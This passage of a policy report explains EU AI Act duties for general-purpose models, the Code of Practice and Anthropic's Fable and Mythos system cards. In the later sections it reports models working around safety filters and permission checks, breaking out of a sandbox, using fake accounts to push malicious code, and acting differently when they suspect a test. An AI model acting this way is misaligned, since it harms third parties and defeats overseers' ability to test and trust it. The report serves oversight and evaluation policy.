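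This threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. The extra text does not suddenly make the second model able to design a weapon, and a developer with better data may build a more capable model with less computing. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who drafted the EU's safety code for these models said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties. They thought the threshold might soon no longer suit the models it was meant for. The Commission can amend the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it.

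### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol fixes details such as the wording of the tasks and the number of attempts, so that another team can repeat the test. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. The provider must document this testing and use it to identify and mitigate systemic risks. If testers extract instructions for a weapon, for example, the provider must act to reduce the risk as well as record the result.

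Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 9(8)'s rule on setting metrics and thresholds in advance, or of Article 10's rule on data that reflect the place of use. It also doesn't specify when to test, although under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model "in particular" before its first release. A model needs no conformity assessment and carries no CE mark. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists other duties for these providers, including notifying the Commission and assessing and mitigating risks.

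According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and releases that system. The provider's duties therefore apply even if it sells only the finished product. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

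The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these short requirements. Independent experts wrote it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Commission received the final text in July 2025. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the chapter names four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must write scenarios showing how each risk they identify could lead to real-world harm. In one scenario, a person with a basic scientific education might ask the model for help with each step of making a known poison. The scenario shapes the test, much as the intended purpose does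 for a hiring tool. Testers could check whether people with that education get further with the model than without it.

Large-scale discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use could also be a systemic risk, because the definition covers harm to fundamental rights. But it is not one of the four named risks, so providers can more easily conclude that they don't need to test for it.

METR (2025), a US non-profit that tests AI models, has outlined a company safety framework that draws on the Code. Under this framework, the company sets points during development that trigger lighter and fuller evaluations. It also leaves safety margins and includes open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

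A model can appear safer than it is if testers fail to bring out its full capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires testers to use methods that minimise both this problem and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Testers might give the model more computing time, better prompts, tools, extra training, or scaffolding (software that helps it work through a long task in steps).

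Several attempts at the same task can also reveal more. A measure called pass@5 gives the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model completes a dangerous step in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the result is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Reporting only the best result is realistic here, because an attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one. The same practice was misleading for the CV tool.

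A model that can only write text poses different risks from the same model with a web browser and access to a bank account. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models and not to systems, but its signatories accept that they must consider the software a model may foreseeably become part of and the computing power available to it.

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, a provider is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable in a field with few specialists, but it could leave the most unusual risks with the least outside testing.

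Finally, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. The provider normally submits the report by the day of release, but in some cases may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The release does not require the Office's approval.

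### Who has signed, and what signing proves

The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to extracts from the Commission's list on ai-for-less-suffering.pages.dev. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have the same duties under Article 55. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that these companies may show compliance in other ways. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists less administrative work and more legal certainty as the benefits of signing.

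A company that signs the Code promises to follow a method, but its signature is not evidence that a particular model is safe or that the company has tested it well. Following the Code also has less legal force than following a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of compliance. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models, and thinks it may influence expectations elsewhere.

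### A worked case: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Developers usually publish their test results in a "system card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos allows more of these tasks and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic follows an internal framework that covers both the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI.

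Anthropic chose which version to test according to the question. It used Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to find out what ordinary users would experience. Some tests used a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. The card does not arrange its results by the Code's four risks, but most of the main findings fit under them:

| Risk in the Code | How Anthropic tested it | Main result |
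|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Trials run by people, and automated tests | Could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts |
| Cyberattacks | Tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software | The strongest overall abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Loss of control | Automated audits of behaviour, and monitoring of use inside the company | Risk of catastrophic harm "low", where earlier assessments had found it "very low" |
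| Harmful manipulation | A simulated influence campaign run by the helpful-only version | A score in the range for a higher risk level, which Anthropic called inconclusive |

The model's behavior varied by setting. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better on Anthropic's claude.ai website, where it receives standing safety instructions. Anthropic also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model while it wrote code, operated a computer or browsed the web.

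During trial use inside Anthropic, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity.

The manipulation result is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones and because the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but neither shows that the model is safe. Anthropic released the model with safeguards that the tested version lacked, which reduces the concern but leaves the result inconclusive.

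Anthropic gave loss of control a worse rating because it had become more uncertain, not because of a poor test score. Its uncertainty grew after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which were real incidents that revealed something the planned tests had not.

Ten weeks later, the company replaced this model with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the new card's results from trials in which people used the model on hard scientific tasks. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

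Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but reasonably asks what score would have reached it. Article 9(8) would require the maker of a hiring tool to set such a number before the test, but Article 55 does not require this of the maker of a model that might help with biological weapons. The Code does ask providers to define risk levels in advance, but a level described in words, such as "could replace rare experts", leaves much more to judgement after the results are in than a number does.

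### When a model suspects a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, without anyone having programmed them to. They learn from huge amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and an artificial scenario can contain many clues that it is a test.

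*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the released model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

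Anthropic's own audits produced a lower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that researchers examined signals inside the model and found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The 43% figure is compatible with the higher one because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

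The effect on safety depends on how much the behaviour changes. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of tests when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it is suspicious 96% of the time, the testers will observe this rate:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

If real work never made the model suspicious, the rate in use would be 10%, about seven times the rate in testing. Reporting results separately for tests where the model was suspicious and tests where it wasn't helps only if there are enough tests. In 100 tests, the model would be unsuspecting in about four. Even if all four went well, the true rate in such cases could be as high as 53%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

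These numbers are invented, and cheema mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic can replace them with real ones. In cheema's view, the new system card gives little or no estimate of how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could try to estimate this by suppressing the internal signals linked to suspicion and rerunning the same tests.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations.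 The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence that something is wrong, even if the model thought nobody in the test was real. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspected a test, since it might not continue outside one.

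Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at noticing tests, and outside observers can't always tell which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Developers can make their tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work. They can also monitor the model after release, when most of its tasks are real. This avoids much of the problem, but developers then find faults only once the model is in use.

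### Do developers choose their own tests?

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 itself and decided which results to call conclusive. It therefore has the same conflict of interest as the German company, with far more money at stake.

Developers have good reasons to run many of the tests, because they know where earlier versions failed and can safely work with a version that has no safeguards, which could be dangerous if misused. Outside evaluators can check the work, but the developer often controls what they see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but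 readers cannot know whether a harsher one would have been published. The reviewers expect different terms in future, after Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

Time is another limitation. In June, METR (2026) quickly evaluated Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It hoped to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities but could not, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. METR (2026) also evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, recording its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic later had the chance to edit METR's summary.

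Developers can reply that they also test throughout training, so the weeks before release are not the only chance to find a problem. If a new version differs little from the last, testers can still learn a good deal from earlier results. Longer outside access would also delay useful products and increase the risk that a powerful model leaks. These points justify a short outside test of a minor update, but they are less convincing for Mythos 5.2, which METR considered substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

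The Code calls for appropriate access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. A minimum access period for each type of risk, with longer periods for larger advances, would make it harder for a developer to claim that three days is sufficient.

### Results that do not carry over to products

The German company would learn little about its CV tool from a system card. Anthropic's card includes tests of social bias and of performance in several languages, and states that the model's output quality varies by language. But it does not show how many qualified Polish warehouse workers a hiring tool would reject.

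The claude.ai result shows that even safety findings may not transfer between contexts. The same model handled harmful requests better with Anthropic's standing instructions than without them. A company that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions, adds tools and may train it further, and each of these can change how the model behaves.

The defence of the Act is that it was always meant to require separate tests for models and for the high-risk systems built on them. The model's maker looks for dangers that no customer could find or fix alone, such as help with biological weapons, and the provider of each high-risk system tests it for the use the provider knows. This division makes sense because it would be wasteful for every maker of hiring software to test its tool for biological risks.

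This division works less well for products between the two groups. A company might build a homework assistant that is not high-risk and uses another company's model. The model's maker has tested for catastrophes, and Article 9 does not apply to the assistant, so the Act may not require anyone to check whether the assistant gives children reliable answers. The division also depends on model makers sharing what they know, and the German company is entitled to much less of that information than the AI Office is.

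### The AI Office's own tests

The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself under Article 92 rather than rely on the developer's results. It may do so to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

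The Office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before demanding access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. According to Hill, enforcement for models already on the market in August 2025 starts in August 2027.

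The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. By early December 2026 it had only sent requests for information, despite the reported plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Those requests could lead to an evaluation, since unsatisfactory answers are among the grounds for opening one. For an unreleased model, the dispute over the research exclusion would have to be settled first.

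An official evaluation would give the public a result that the developer had not chosen or edited. But the Office would need testers who can design hard enough tasks, which even METR lacked for Mythos 5, and the model might suspect that it was being tested here too. The Office could reduce the second problem by also requesting the developer's monitoring records, which show what the model did during real work.
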